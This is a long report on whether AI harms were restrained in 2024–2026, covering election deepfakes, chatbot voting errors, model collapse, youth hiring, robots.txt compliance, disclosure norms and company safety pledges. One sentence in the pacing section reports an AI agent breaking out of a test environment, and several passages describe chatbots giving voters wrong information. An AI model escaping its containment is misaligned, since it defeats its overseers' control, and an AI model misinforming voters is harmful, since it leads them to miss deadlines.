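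WIRED's list of 78 cases also leaves out fakes so convincing that nobody caught them, and it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The German Marshall Fund's list for the same elections has 133 entries, which suggests that WIRED missed some, but both numbers are small for a year in which so many countries voted.

### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

If deepfakes had little effect in 2024 because campaigns hardly used them, they should have had more effect in the 2026 American midterms, when campaigns used them more. The best count of AI-made ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Its reports for May, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and for September, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), show how quickly these ads spread. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on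 AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the October figures.

| 2026 | Ads found | Spending on them | Share that disclosed the use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 48% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |

The project found less than $50,000 of spending to promote AI-generated political ads in the whole 2024 election cycle. The 2026 total reached $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). In the October count, Republican candidates and groups had paid for 81% of the ads.

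The project's staff call their numbers an undercount, because they often can't tell whether an ad used AI. They found the ads through news reports, their own viewing and searches for disclaimers. Ads with disclaimers are the easiest to find, so the true disclosure rate is probably even lower than 27%. Many of the undisclosed ads may still have been legal, because there is no federal rule and most state laws on AI in political ads require labels only on deepfakes. More than 30 states had some law on such ads by June, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

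Some of the ads were plainly fabrications. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appears to say "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist." The group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads mocking Talarico within several days.

After Talarico won the election, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that the ads had failed to move voters (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

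The result in Texas is weak evidence by itself, since Talarico might have won by more without the ads. The national result isn't much stronger, because although Republicans ran most of the AI ads and lost heavily, it was a bad year for their party and they would probably have lost with or without AI ads. Measuring the ads' effect would require showing them to some voters, chosen at random, and not to others.

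Researchers have measured the effects of ordinary political ads many times. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 of them on about 34,000 people in 2016 and found very small effects, which varied little between ads or between groups of viewers. There is no obvious reason why AI-made ads should be more persuasive, though they may be. AI mainly lowers the cost of making an ad, which was seldom the obstacle. By October, campaigns had spent an average of about $620,000 on each ad the project found, mostly to get it in front of voters. Saving even $20,000 on production would have cut that average by about 3%.

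These figures also make it unlikely that the law or campaigns' own restraint kept the ads scarce. Spending rose more than 3,000-fold in two years, and most of the ads carried no label.

The harm could still arrive. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), the radio version of the NPR story, reports that data AI companies gathered during this election will help them target future ads at very specific audiences. Better targeting might overcome some of the limits on demand, because a campaign could show each voter the falsehood they are most inclined to believe. However, this is a guess about a future election, and people made similar guesses about targeted social media ads ten years ago.

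### Wrong answers and doubts about what is real

While reporters watched for deepfakes, many voters were asking chatbots how to vote. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the midterms that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive voters, and a search for fabricated videos would not find it.

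The main evidence is a large test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which collected 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and AI search tools about 63 battleground races (Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026). 5.9% of answers contained a mistake that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a registration deadline.

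If a million people each asked one such question, about 59,000 (5.9%) would get an answer that could mislead them. The true number is probably lower. The 5.9% is an average across products, and ChatGPT has far more users than most of the others. It was wrong or outdated on one voting question in ten, while Claude was wrong on one in three and Copilot on one in four. Many people would also have checked an official website or already known the date. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

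Some evidence favours the chatbots. The AI Security Institute found that around one in eight British voters had used chatbots for political information at the 2024 general election. People who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. This doesn't really conflict with the American results, because a chatbot can explain a party's tax policy well and still give the wrong deadline for registering to vote.

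Lifting a precaution may also have let a problem through here. Late in the 2024 American campaign, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering questions about the election. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer more of these questions, and that a study had found nearly a third of their voting answers incomplete or outdated. Anyone who had looked only at 2024 might have concluded that these products posed no risk to voters. But most of the answers were correct, and blocking the questions withholds those too.

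Chatbots may also be more persuasive than videos. In an experiment before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had likely Trump voters talk to an AI model that argued for Kamala Harris. They moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, which the researchers put at roughly four times the effect of typical campaign ads. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and a campaign would have to find people willing to argue with its chatbot.

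Another possible harm is that voters stop believing genuine evidence. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry about this as much as about people falling for fakes. A politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is AI-made, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested a similar tactic on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when fake videos were rarer and less convincing, so the result for video may no longer hold.

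The fear that deepfakes would swing national elections seems to have rested on a wrong idea of how persuasion works. We can be fairly confident of this for 2024 but only moderately confident for 2026, because nobody has published an experiment on the new ads. We should be much less confident that AI has done elections no harm, because researchers have only begun to measure bad voting advice and lost trust. Faked sexual images of real people, which Kapoor and Narayanan also treat as a serious danger, can do harm without persuading anyone.

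### Whether models decay when they train on model output

Developers train language models on text from the internet, and a growing share of that text comes from language models. In July 2024 *Nature* published an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues that tested the possible effect of this. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, the model answered a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this decline "model collapse".

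When each model is trained only on text generated by the previous one, rare topics disappear first. If a disease comes up in only one sentence in a thousand, the text a model generates to train the next one may not mention it at all. The next model then can't learn about the disease, and neither can any model after it. More common topics last longer, but over enough rounds they disappear by chance too.

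Model collapse requires each new collection of training data to replace the old one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested what happens if developers keep the original data and add the new model-generated text to it. Models trained only on the latest output got steadily worse, while models trained on all the data accumulated so far did not.

To see why, suppose a model learns the average height in a country from the measurements of 1,000 people. Its estimate will be slightly off. It then generates 1,000 invented heights around that estimate, and the next model learns from those. The table, calculated for this example, gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

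| Model in the series | New data replace the old | New data join the old | All data are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10th | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100th | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

When model-generated data replace the old training data, each model starts from its predecessor's error and adds another of about the same size, so the error grows without limit. When the new data are added to the old, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the collection, so its random error can shift the estimate by only a tenth as much, which adds a hundredth as much squared error. Relative to the first batch's squared error, the total is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a broad range of statistical models.

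*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that by the hundredth model, only 1% of the data comes from real people, and the share keeps falling towards zero. The error still stays bounded because the real data is never removed from the collection.

As the last column shows, the hundredth model would have been a hundred times more accurate than the first if every batch had come from real people. Instead, it is somewhat worse. Avoiding collapse is therefore a low standard, because an internet full of AI text could slow the improvement of models considerably without ever making them decay.

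This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the research. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. But it compares the mixture with an equal amount of purely real data, so "collapse" there means doing worse than a model trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether models keep getting worse from one round to the next, so both findings can be right. Their reassuring result also has exceptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that adding to the data prevents collapse if the models meet certain mathematical conditions, but that some models collapse badly even when the earlier data is kept.

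Developers come much closer to adding new data than to replacing old data. They have no reason to throw away their older collections, and they can choose which new text to include. They also train on model output deliberately, often after checking it, for example by keeping only programs that pass their tests. Those checks add information that the model did not supply. Even Shumailov and colleagues found only a minor decline when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when model output fully replaces real data, but it also finds that keeping as little as 1% real data changes the outcome.

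The newest models are also far more capable than those of 2024, as the tests of GPT-6 Astra show, even though AI text has since spread across the internet. The predicted collapse has not happened, mainly because the prediction was based on a way of training that nobody uses. Developers have also helped by filtering their data. This explanation deserves high confidence, but it is much less certain that models have lost nothing. Popular benchmarks include few questions about obscure diseases or small languages, so models could be getting worse at these while their scores rise. Testing successive models on the same set of rare facts would show whether they are. A decline in new human writing, on sites such as Stack Overflow, would also hurt future models, and no amount of old data could make up for it.

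### Low unemployment and fewer jobs for the young

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards. Employers cut only 6,000 net jobs that month, in a workforce of more than 150 million. These figures would be very hard to explain if AI had already caused mass job loss.

However, an average can hide job losses in particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They also found no widespread job loss, but among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

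The 19% is the gap in young people's employment between the more exposed occupations and the others, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, their employment had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. For every 100 jobs at the start, there were now 89 in the first group and 110 in the second, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

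The change seems to have come mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and less from dismissals. This partly explains why it hardly shows up in the unemployment rate. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer isn't counted as unemployed if they take a job in a shop, or if they go back to university and stop looking for work. The group is also small. If young people in exposed occupations held 3 of every 100 jobs, for example, an 11% fall in their employment would raise the unemployment rate by only about a third of a percentage point, even if everyone affected looked for work.

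It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), gives several reasons to think it played a part. Employment fell in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and stayed flat or rose where they use it mainly as an aid. Young workers fared worst in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models have also learned. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, and it kept widening well after interest rates had peaked.

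The same summary gives reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the difference between occupations appeared before most people had access to generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results point in the same direction but depend more on the exact method.

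SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The timing slightly weakens the case that AI is the cause, because ChatGPT was not released until November 30, 2022. Any decline that began before then needs another explanation, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. A Brookings review describes the whole field as still in its "first inning".

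Mass job loss has not arrived (high confidence). Prevention is a poor explanation, since American law does little to stop firms from replacing staff with software. It is moderately likely that AI has already made it harder for young people to get their first job in some occupations, a harm the unemployment rate measures poorly. It is much less certain whether wider losses are delayed or will never come, and low unemployment today is weak evidence either way.

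Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would help show whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. If it did, hiring should fall first at the firms that adopted AI first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main results every month, which could show whether the gap is spreading. If it reaches workers in their thirties, or occupations where AI now mostly assists people, mass job loss may only be delayed. If it levels off, a lasting change in whom firms hire for entry-level jobs is more likely.

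## Social norms as a restraint

Most AI-made campaign ads in 2026 carried no label, although many voters would probably have wanted one. A social norm is a rule that people follow, so a wish that people would behave a certain way isn't yet a norm, and neither is a code of conduct that everyone ignores. How far norms can restrain the use of AI depends on what turns such wishes into norms.

### What makes a rule a social norm

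The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential answer in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a translator who tells her clients whenever AI has drafted their text. In Bicchieri's account, she is following a social norm if she prefers to tell them on condition that she believes two things:

- Most other translators tell their clients. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
- Most other translators think she ought to tell hers, and may penalise her if she doesn't. This is a normative expectation.

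The same translator also runs a spelling check on every job, which is a habit because she would do it even if no other translator did. If a statute required her to disclose AI use, a court could fine her whatever her colleagues thought. Her agency might also have a disclosure policy, which exists as soon as a manager writes it down, but it isn't a norm if the translators all ignore it and nobody minds. One rule can be several of these at once. For example, theft breaks both the law and a norm. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that norms can influence people without being written down.

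Researchers can test for a norm by changing what people expect and seeing whether their behaviour changes. In a 2009 experiment, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told people what earlier participants had done, what they had thought was right, or both, and then asked them to divide money with a stranger. When the two messages conflicted, people mostly followed what others had done. A campaigner who complains that nobody discloses AI use may therefore make disclosure rarer.

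A norm can therefore also exist without anyone following it. Every translator in a city might be willing to disclose if the others did, but wrongly believe that the others are unwilling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a related view of norms as "self-fulfilling expectations". Behaviour in such a group can change quickly, because its members need only reliable information about one another.

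### When people keep to norms

In *Order Without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described how ranchers in Shasta County, California, dealt with cattle that strayed onto a neighbour's land. The owner's legal liability depended on where in the county the land was, but the neighbours mostly ignored the law. They thought owners should control their animals, and they kept a rough mental account of damage and favours. If a rancher let his cattle wander, his neighbours at first gossiped about him, and if he persisted, one of them might threaten or even harm the animals. Ellickson argued that useful norms develop in close-knit groups, whose members have some power over each other and hear what the others do.

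The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that people had shared for a long time without ruining them. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers drew lots for their starting places and moved to the next one each day. If someone stayed too long in a good place, the fisher whose turn it was would find them there. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually included people who watched for rule-breaking, and penalties that started small and grew for repeat offenders.

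Neither author gives the following list, which is a reconstruction from both books. Norms tend to hold when:

1. other members can see breaches
2. members expect to deal with each other again
3. sanctions hurt
4. the gain from cheating is modest.

A selfish person will keep the norm if the gain from cheating is smaller than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of the sanction. Suppose a rancher can save $500 on feed by letting his cattle graze next door. If the neighbour has a 90% chance of noticing and would then withdraw help worth $2,000 over the coming years, cheating costs the rancher $1,800 on average, which is more than he saves. A rancher who is selling up next month would still gain by cheating, because the lost help is worth almost nothing to him.

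Calculating whether people gain by breaking a norm leaves out the many who keep it because they think it is right to. The calculation is more useful for judging whether a norm will last once a community encounters people who would cheat if they benefited, and AI has brought many communities into contact with strangers.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies their contents, for instance to train an AI model. Since 1994, website owners have been able to use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to avoid some or all of their pages. An owner who wants OpenAI's training crawler to avoid the whole site writes "User-agent: GPTBot" on one line and "Disallow: /" on the next. This works only if the crawler's operator has programmed it to read and obey the file, because the file itself can't block a crawler.

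The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards, published a formal version of the protocol in 2022, but compliance is still voluntary. However, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) mentions legal research arguing that operators who violate the protocol could face legal consequences.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how crawlers responded to changes in the robots.txt file on one busy website at their institution, Duke University. They changed the file every two weeks. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then asked most bots to keep to one section of the site, and finally asked most to stay out altogether. The table shows how far some of the bots complied. For the total ban, it gives the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt itself, the only file it was still allowed to read.

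| Bot and its operator | Promised to obey? | 30-second wait | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
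| HeadlessChrome (operators unknown) | Unknown | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Across all types of bot, average compliance fell from 62% with the 30-second wait to 26% with the total ban. The first figure overstates how many bots were following the rule, because many visited so rarely that they would have waited 30 seconds anyway.

Apple's low score may also be misleading. According to Apple's published guidance, Applebot follows the instructions for Google's crawler if a file mentions that crawler but not Applebot. Duke's file allowed Google's crawler, so Applebot may have been following Apple's rule. Since Applebot was by far the busiest AI search crawler in the wider data, this could explain much of the poor result for AI search crawlers as a group.

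HeadlessChrome is a browser that runs without a screen, and people who don't want to identify their scrapers often use it. It almost never complied with the ban. This fits the condition that others must be able to see breaches. A website owner can find GPTBot in the site's records and complain to OpenAI, but has nobody to complain to about an anonymous visitor. Kim, Bock and colleagues also found signs that some bots used the names of more respectable ones.

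More recent data come from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots for access and so has a commercial interest in alarming figures. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 went against robots.txt, about four times the share it had found earlier. Digiday reports that the share was 30% by the fourth quarter and that ChatGPT was the worst offender.

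The trade site PPC Land reports that TollBit counts any request for a forbidden page as a breach, regardless of the operator's own rules. This includes requests from ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT about it. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to these visits because a person requested them. Publishers may reply that the person would otherwise have visited the site. In the Duke test in early 2025, ChatGPT-User complied fully with the total ban, but TollBit later found it on forbidden pages at nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files. Some of the apparent decline in compliance therefore reflects a dispute about what the norm covers.

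Companies that break the norm can face sanctions. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers and removed the company from its list of trusted bots. Perplexity disputed the accusation. A block by Cloudflare hurts far more than a complaint from one blogger, but Cloudflare has to identify the bot first. Companies also gain a lot from cheating, because AI search products need fresh pages every day. The norm seems fairly strong for well-known companies' training crawlers and weak for almost all other crawlers.

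### When honesty about AI costs people trust

Many workplaces are developing a norm that people should say when they have used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16% less if the professor admitted using AI for grading. Trust still fell when the person added that a human had checked the work.

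Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found much the same in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), which covers four experiments with about 4,400 people. Participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got help from other sources. Participants also expected to be judged this way for using AI themselves, and were less willing to tell managers and colleagues about it.

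An employee who knows that admitting to AI use lowers trust has a reason to keep quiet about it. Schilke and Reimann found that people were trusted even less if someone else exposed them, but exposure is uncertain. Suppose that admitting to AI use lowers trust by 16 points and being exposed lowers it by 30. Hiding it then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 53%, which it rarely is for a well-edited email.

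The problem seems to come from a conflict between two norms. Colleagues expect people to be open about using AI, but they also hold to the older norm that people should do their own work, and disclosing AI use looks like admitting they haven't. Colleagues therefore penalize the people who disclose it. If only honest employees are penalized, managers will also learn less about where their firm uses AI, and may miss the resulting mistakes.

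The social penalty for using AI may not last. In a hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, managers who seldom used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while managers who used it often preferred candidates who did. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. As more managers use AI themselves, workers should face a smaller penalty for admitting that they use it. But most participants were judging people they had only read about, so the experiments provide little evidence of how a colleague of ten years would react.

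Organisers can also make disclosure less revealing by requiring it from everyone. If every report has a line about AI use, including reports written without AI, the line no longer singles anyone out. At least one scientific conference is now trying this.

### Communities that write their norms down

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It used to receive about 800 papers a year and relied heavily on researchers who knew its high standards to hold back weak work. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's 2027 programme committee explains why it no longer trusts this restraint. AI has made it much easier to produce a paper on an important problem without understanding it, and authors from outside the field may not know or care what people in the field think of them.

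The committee adopted five rules, which it calls experiments. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors must give their names, although submissions to the previous edition were anonymous. The conference posts every submission publicly. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Everyone may use language models but must disclose how, and the committee suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if only to say that the authors used no AI.

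These are formal rules, but several of them work by strengthening a norm. The committee wants authors to "be willing to stand behind their work", and making papers public with authors' names on them lets the whole field see who is unwilling to do so. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a recorded talk of 20 to 30 minutes with the author visible, which is harder to fake than the text. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

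The rules have not kept the number of submissions down. The committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely, and its public list shows 1,665. There might have been more without the rules, since submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. A limit of five papers does not stop a thousand newcomers from sending one each. Watching a 25-minute video for every paper would take almost 700 hours, or about seven for each of the committee's 99 members, which may be why watching them is optional. It is not yet known whether the accepted papers will be better, because authors will not hear the decisions until February 2027.

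The volunteers behind curl tried a tougher sanction against worthless security reports. From May 2025 they asked everyone who reported a security hole whether AI had helped, and they promised to ban anyone who sent careless AI output, but the bad reports kept coming. A ban does little to deter a stranger who can open another account and never expects to deal with the project again, and a single valid report could earn a substantial payment. The project later stopped paying for reports, which directly reduced the gain from cheating but also took the reward away from people who had found real faults.

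Curl's rule targeted bad reports, which its volunteers could see. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, went further in April 2024 and banned contributions made with the help of AI. Such a rule may discourage honest contributors, but good AI-assisted code often looks like any other code, so it is hard to know how many people obey.

### Promises by the developers of AI models

The companies that build foundation models are few and well known, and their staff move between them, so the conditions for social norms look better among them than among anonymous bug hunters. Some practices have spread. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was unusual at the time, but Google later did something similar when it initially gave Gemini 4 Carbon to trusted cyber defenders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies on how they would handle severe risks, and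 many have done so.

It is less clear that these practices are social norms in Bicchieri's sense, because a company might be cautious for its own reasons. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has said that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This suggests a conditional preference, since OpenAI could do less if its rivals did.

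Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured how well companies keep such promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the American government from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

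A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because firms have good reason to keep security measures secret. But outsiders can't tell a secretive firm from a careless one, so neither loses reputation. This commitment therefore fails almost completely to meet the condition that others can see breaches.

Even a visible breach may do a company little harm. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation, which it published some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google got some bad publicity, but there is no sign that it lost many users over the delay.

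### The pacing proposals of November 2026

Three recent documents go beyond publishing policies and address how fast or how safely companies should build the most capable models. On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on slowing development, and OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

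| | What it commits companies to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Disclosing known risks, supporting outside tests "where appropriate", and being able to shut models down | Deadlines, common limits on risk, penalties |
| Amodei's essay | A delay of at least six weeks before Anthropic trains its next model, and access for outside evaluators | How long Anthropic will continue, and whether anyone else will join |
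| OpenAI's proposal | No specific action | Where the first limit lies, who checks, what follows a breach |

The Paris Call has the most signatories. The official text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The promise on outside testing applies only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company that changes nothing could plausibly claim to comply. The promise to be able to shut models down is firmer, but outsiders would struggle to check it.

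Amodei's essay has had the most immediate effect. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks is a significant sacrifice when the best open model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. But Anthropic made the decision alone and could reverse it without anyone else's agreement, and Amodei's main proposal in the essay is legislation.

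*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one company's conduct can become a norm for all companies. Amodei asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have mentioned it. Skilled engineers are scarce, so losing them is a painful sanction. However, the evidence is the recollection of an executive whose company benefits from the story.

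Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, which would give rivals a false idea of the practice's importance. Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate", so other companies could match it and still be unsafe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. Both criticisms would apply even if every American company followed Anthropic's example, because the norm itself could still be too weak.

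OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for deliberate limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make breaches easier to see if someone outside the company did the measuring. Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and they could help with this.

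OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared, because otherwise careful companies would fall behind the others. According to Constantin, OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September when an agent broke out of a test environment, and it says this came "at a real competitive cost". In Bicchieri's terms, both companies have now announced what they think everyone ought to do, but neither can yet be confident that the others will do it. A company that cheats may gain a lead of months in a very valuable market, which makes this the hardest of the four conditions to meet.

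### Whether norms form too slowly

The record so far suggests that norms on AI can form faster than attitudes to smoking changed, which took decades. This matters because leading AI models change every few months. OpenAI announced its GPTBot web crawler in August 2023. By the end of that year, 48% of the most popular news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites by July 2025.

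Academic conferences have also changed their rules quickly. STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, switched from anonymous papers to named, public ones from one year to the next. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text for 2026. For 2027 it allows such text if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). ITCS, another theory conference, has largely copied the AI rules that STOC and its sister conference FOCS used in 2026. These groups could act quickly because they already had committees, deadlines and members who knew each other.

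Law is often slower than social norms. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a government had started drafting a rule on AI-written papers after the flood of submissions began, it would probably still be consulting on it.

But announcing a norm is much quicker than getting the people it is meant for to follow it. Website owners changed their robots.txt files within months, yet TollBit found that the share of AI requests ignoring those files rose through 2025. Many owners have not said anything about AI. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* found that only 12.7% of sites told AI crawlers by name to stay away. Another 27.2% told all bots to stay away, which doesn't show what their owners think about AI in particular.

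The objection that norms form too slowly is therefore weaker for a conference, which can refuse a paper, than for a website owner, who has to recognise a crawler before turning it away. It is strongest for the pacing proposals. If a company would need a year to trust that its rivals were holding back, and the rivals could overtake it in three months, it would have to risk being overtaken long before the norm had formed.

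## When customers and competitors make firms careful

A company can still have a selfish reason to be careful when it doubts its rivals will hold back. If its chatbot gives customers bad advice, some will cancel, and the company will lose money whatever norms its industry has. Market discipline is the pressure on a firm to be careful because carelessness loses it customers, staff, investors or partners. It can work much faster than a norm, but only against some kinds of harm.

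### Five premises

The theory comes from the economics of product safety, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied to AI companies. If buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they will refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it, and the seller's reputation will suffer as well. The following list is a reconstruction of what has to be true for this to remove a hazard without new law:

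1. The customer bears the harm.
2. The customer can trace the harm to the product.
3. The customer can switch to something safer.
4. The firm loses more from the harm than the safeguard would cost.
5. Failures are small and frequent enough for buyers and sellers to learn from them.

AI programming tools come fairly close to meeting all five. If a tool writes code that doesn't run, the programmer loses an hour, sees the error message and can try a rival's tool the same afternoon. The company hears about such failures every day, and fixing them wins it customers.

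Askell and colleagues doubted that AI products in general would be like this. Most buyers of AI can't inspect what they're buying, just as airline passengers can't inspect the flight software. Companies may not know how risky their own models are, because neural networks are hard to interpret, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety. Waiting for failures to reveal the danger is also a poor plan if one failure could be catastrophic.

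When failures are rare, buyers learn very little from a firm's record about how careful it is, even if the failures are terrible. Suppose a careless firm has a 5% chance of a disaster each year. It has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the power 10) of going ten years without one, during which its record will look as good as a careful rival's.

The theory assumes that firms care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues call a kind of worst case. People who run or work at AI companies often care how their products affect others, and this mostly makes firms more cautious.

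### What a flaw costs the firm that leaves it in

Suppose a chatbot company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year. A flaw in the product harms 1% of them, or 100,000 people, and a tenth of those people cancel. The company loses 10,000 subscribers and $2.4 million of its $2.4 billion in annual revenue.

That $2.4 million is the most the company will spend each year on a fix for this reason alone. If the flaw costs each victim $100, the total harm is $10 million a year. A fix costing $5 million a year would then be well worth it for the subscribers, but the company would lose $2.6 million a year by paying for it.

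The true cap is probably lower, because the company also saves the cost of serving the people who leave. If serving each of them costs $100, the company loses only $1.4 million. Free users matter even less to it, unless it shows them advertisements.

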